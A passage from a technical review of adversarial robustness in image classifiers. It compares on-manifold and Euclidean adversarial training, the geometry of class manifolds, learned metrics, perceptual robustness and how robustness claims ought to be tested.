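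Combined training was better than either method alone against fog, snow and Euclidean attacks, but it also used two perturbed copies of each image in every update. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a second pixel attack, or unattacked images from the generator, would have helped as much. Adding the on-manifold adversary to TRADES raised accuracy on unaltered images from 69.88% to 73.17% but lowered accuracy under the pixel attack from 46.06% to 42.57%.

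Huang and Ding's method resisted pixel attacks far better than Lin and colleagues' on-manifold training, although both methods' adversaries were supposed to stay on the manifold. The likely reason is Huang and Ding's Jacobian penalty. In the example of the line, it would shrink the vertical weight, which doesn't affect how the output changes along the line.

### Why ordinary distance is not enough either

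An adversary that moves inputs equally in all directions has a different weakness. It tests the neighbourhood of each training example, but an attacker can start from any real input, including one between training examples.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested adversarial training on two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, one for each class. They used 450 training examples, spaced so that every point on the planes was within a distance of 1 of an example, and trained against an attack of radius 1. Attacks of a smaller radius still succeeded on test points midway between the examples, and became easier as the number of dimensions grew. Using 1,682 or 6,498 examples helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, resisted every attack with the original 450.

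Volume explains part of the difference. To resist all changes of up to a given size, the classifier must be right throughout a tube of that radius around the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula implies that, for a plane in d dimensions with examples on a grid like theirs, balls of the same radius around the examples fill at most π/d of the tube, which is 3% when d is 100 and 0.1% when d is 3,072. A network may still classify the rest of the tube correctly, but its training doesn't require it to.

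An adversary with a low tangential cost and a moderate normal cost could reach more of the tube, because it could move along the manifold to an unseen point and then leave it there. This is the best argument for using a learned cost against real attackers, but it applies only if the normal cost is low enough to allow moves off the manifold. Lin and colleagues' combined training doesn't test this argument, because their two adversaries move separately from the same starting image.

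### What networks accept as a cat

Later work has not settled why networks are so vulnerable off the manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not they resemble anything real. They start from random noise, change it until the network assigns it to the class with a probability above 0.9, and repeat this many times. They then measure how many dimensions the resulting images occupy with the participation ratio,

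(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 2 if two directions have equal variance and the others have none.

Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10, while the images a standard network accepts have a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts exponentially many images that no person would. They argue that this leaves every image close to the accepted region of every class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Accepted images began to look like real animals only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks, such as a deer class with a ratio of 80.

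Part of this correlation may come from the sampling method. Random noise already fills nearly all 3,072 dimensions. If a network accepts the noise after only a small change, the resulting images fill nearly all of them too. The ratio therefore partly measures how far the noise had to move. Salvatore and colleagues report the correlation between this distance and the ratio as a second confirmation of their theory.

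Their evidence does not establish their further suggestion that robustness is impossible without lowering the dimension. In the example of the line, a classifier with weights (1, 0) classifies a whole half-plane as positive with high confidence. That region has two dimensions and the data have one, yet no vertical move can change the label. One of their networks with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so moderate robustness is compatible with a very high dimension.

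The implication is still unfavourable for a transport cost that forbids moves normal to the manifold. Training would never include off-manifold inputs, so it would not push the network to stop accepting them. The robust networks in the study were not explicitly trained to reduce the dimension, but adversarial training, the usual defence, does include off-manifold inputs.

### More pixels, smaller changes

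Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, used real images to test the effect of input dimension. They shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They then trained 192 networks, each at one size, using four architectures, with or without defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value at which an attack succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images.

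The table gives their results for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The last two columns convert the same changes into total Euclidean distance.

| Images | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | 400 pixels | Euclidean distance, 64 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

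The change per pixel fell by a factor of 6 to 23, so the attacks became harder to see. But the larger images contain 39 times as many numbers, and the total distance rose. So whether the networks became more or less robust depends on whether we measure an attack by its change per pixel or its total distance.

The example with m normal directions can produce a similar pattern. If each normal weight is 1/√m instead of 0.1, the shortest successful move stays at 0.71 for every m, while the change per coordinate shrinks as m grows. A tangent-only adversary would show neither effect in this example, because the extra coordinates give it no new moves. Enlarging a real image may also add detail that belongs to the manifold, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of normal directions.

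Some theorems imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, but they assume that each class spreads out over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class of images in a box aligned with its principal directions and found that the volume of the box shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. The classes therefore don't spread out as the theorems assume, so the theorems don't rule out a robust classifier for these images. The researchers leave open whether the vulnerability comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

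### When the learned distance is the weak point

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Provably Robust Metric Learning* that a nearest-neighbour classifier can be easier to attack when it uses a learned distance than when it uses Euclidean distance. The existing methods they studied learn a Mahalanobis matrix and aim for accuracy on unaltered data.

Their analysis starts with an input x, an example x⁺ of the same class and an example x⁻ of another class. If D(x, x′) is the squared distance under Λ, the shortest Euclidean move that brings x at least as close to x⁻ as to x⁺ has length

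[D(x, x⁻) − D(x, x⁺)] / (2‖Λ(x⁺ − x⁻)‖),

or zero if the numerator is negative. A large entry in Λ raises the numerator, which looks like a wider separation between the classes. But it can raise the denominator more, because the denominator contains the square of that entry under a root.

If x coincides with the first of the two earlier examples, (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), the formula gives 1.00, 0.71 and 0.02 for relative vertical costs of 1, 100 and 10,000. These are the same values as in the table for the robust linear classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier with this metric exaggerates small vertical differences, and a robust linear classifier with the same metric as its transport cost learns to depend on them. The attacker exploits the vertical direction in both cases.

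Wang and colleagues address this by learning a Λ that makes these shortest moves long. They combine the formula over pairs of examples to get a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest successful attack, and adjust Λ to raise that bound. On six data sets, this reduced both the errors under attack and the errors that the guarantee could not rule out, with no more errors on unaltered data than earlier metric-learning methods made. The guarantee applies to the classifier that their matrix defines, so it doesn't carry over to a network that uses the matrix only as a transport cost in training. But a similar check that measures attacks in Euclidean distance while the metric is being learned could reveal a dangerous transport cost before robust training begins.

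Learned distances can also help against attacks. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) trained classifiers to resist any change that was small in perceptual distance, which compares the internal features a neural network computes from two images. They then tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using five kinds of attack not used in training. Their method was more than twice as accurate as the next best when an image counted as correct only if all five attacks failed.

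This result supports learning the distance, but not assigning a high transport cost to every move off the manifold. A perceptual distance should be small for any change that people barely notice, including faint noise that takes an image off the manifold, whereas a manifold cost is high for that noise. The perceptual approach fails if the feature network assigns a large distance to an invisible change, because training then heavily penalizes the simulated adversary for a change that a real attacker can make easily.

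### Tests that could settle the question

Testing a classifier with the distance used in training shows only whether the training worked for that distance. A claim about real attackers also needs tests with attacks measured in ambient distance, preferably in more than one such distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that no single boundary is the most robust under every distance. For two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in about 3,000 dimensions, the most robust boundary against perturbations measured by their largest coordinate change comes within a Euclidean distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere, while the best Euclidean boundary stays 1 away. They also cite tests of a well-known robust MNIST classifier that was trained against attacks limiting the largest pixel change. Its accuracy fell to 35% under a Euclidean attack and to zero under an attack that limited only the number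 of changed pixels.

A defence must also be tested with attacks designed for it. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's MNIST test, attacks designed for a robust network reduced that network's accuracy to zero, while a nearest-neighbour classifier remained 78% accurate on the same images. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which moved each image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes, fooled that classifier but not the robust network. An attack on a classifier trained with tangent projections should likewise use the full gradient, since the attacker has no reason to discard the component normal to the manifold.

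Attacks that rely on gradients can miss adversarial examples, so at least one test should not use them. In a simple test of this kind, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell move each test image towards every other test image in turn, stop at the permitted distance and classify the result. This reduced the accuracy of the robust MNIST network to 90.6%, close to the 88.79% under the best attack known at the time that had full access to the network. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound requires a guarantee like that of Wang and colleagues.

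To credit the learned cost itself with any protection, an experiment also needs a comparison run with ordinary distance, which several of the earlier experiments lacked. Using the same δ doesn't make the two costs comparable, so the two runs should match the average Euclidean length of the adversary's moves, ideally at several lengths.

The results of each run should also include accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a classifier that gives every image the same label resists all attacks. If the aim is to handle natural change, the test also needs real data from another time, place or source. Lin and colleagues' single-step on-manifold classifier would rank first of their five classifiers on unaltered photographs but next to last under a pixel attack.
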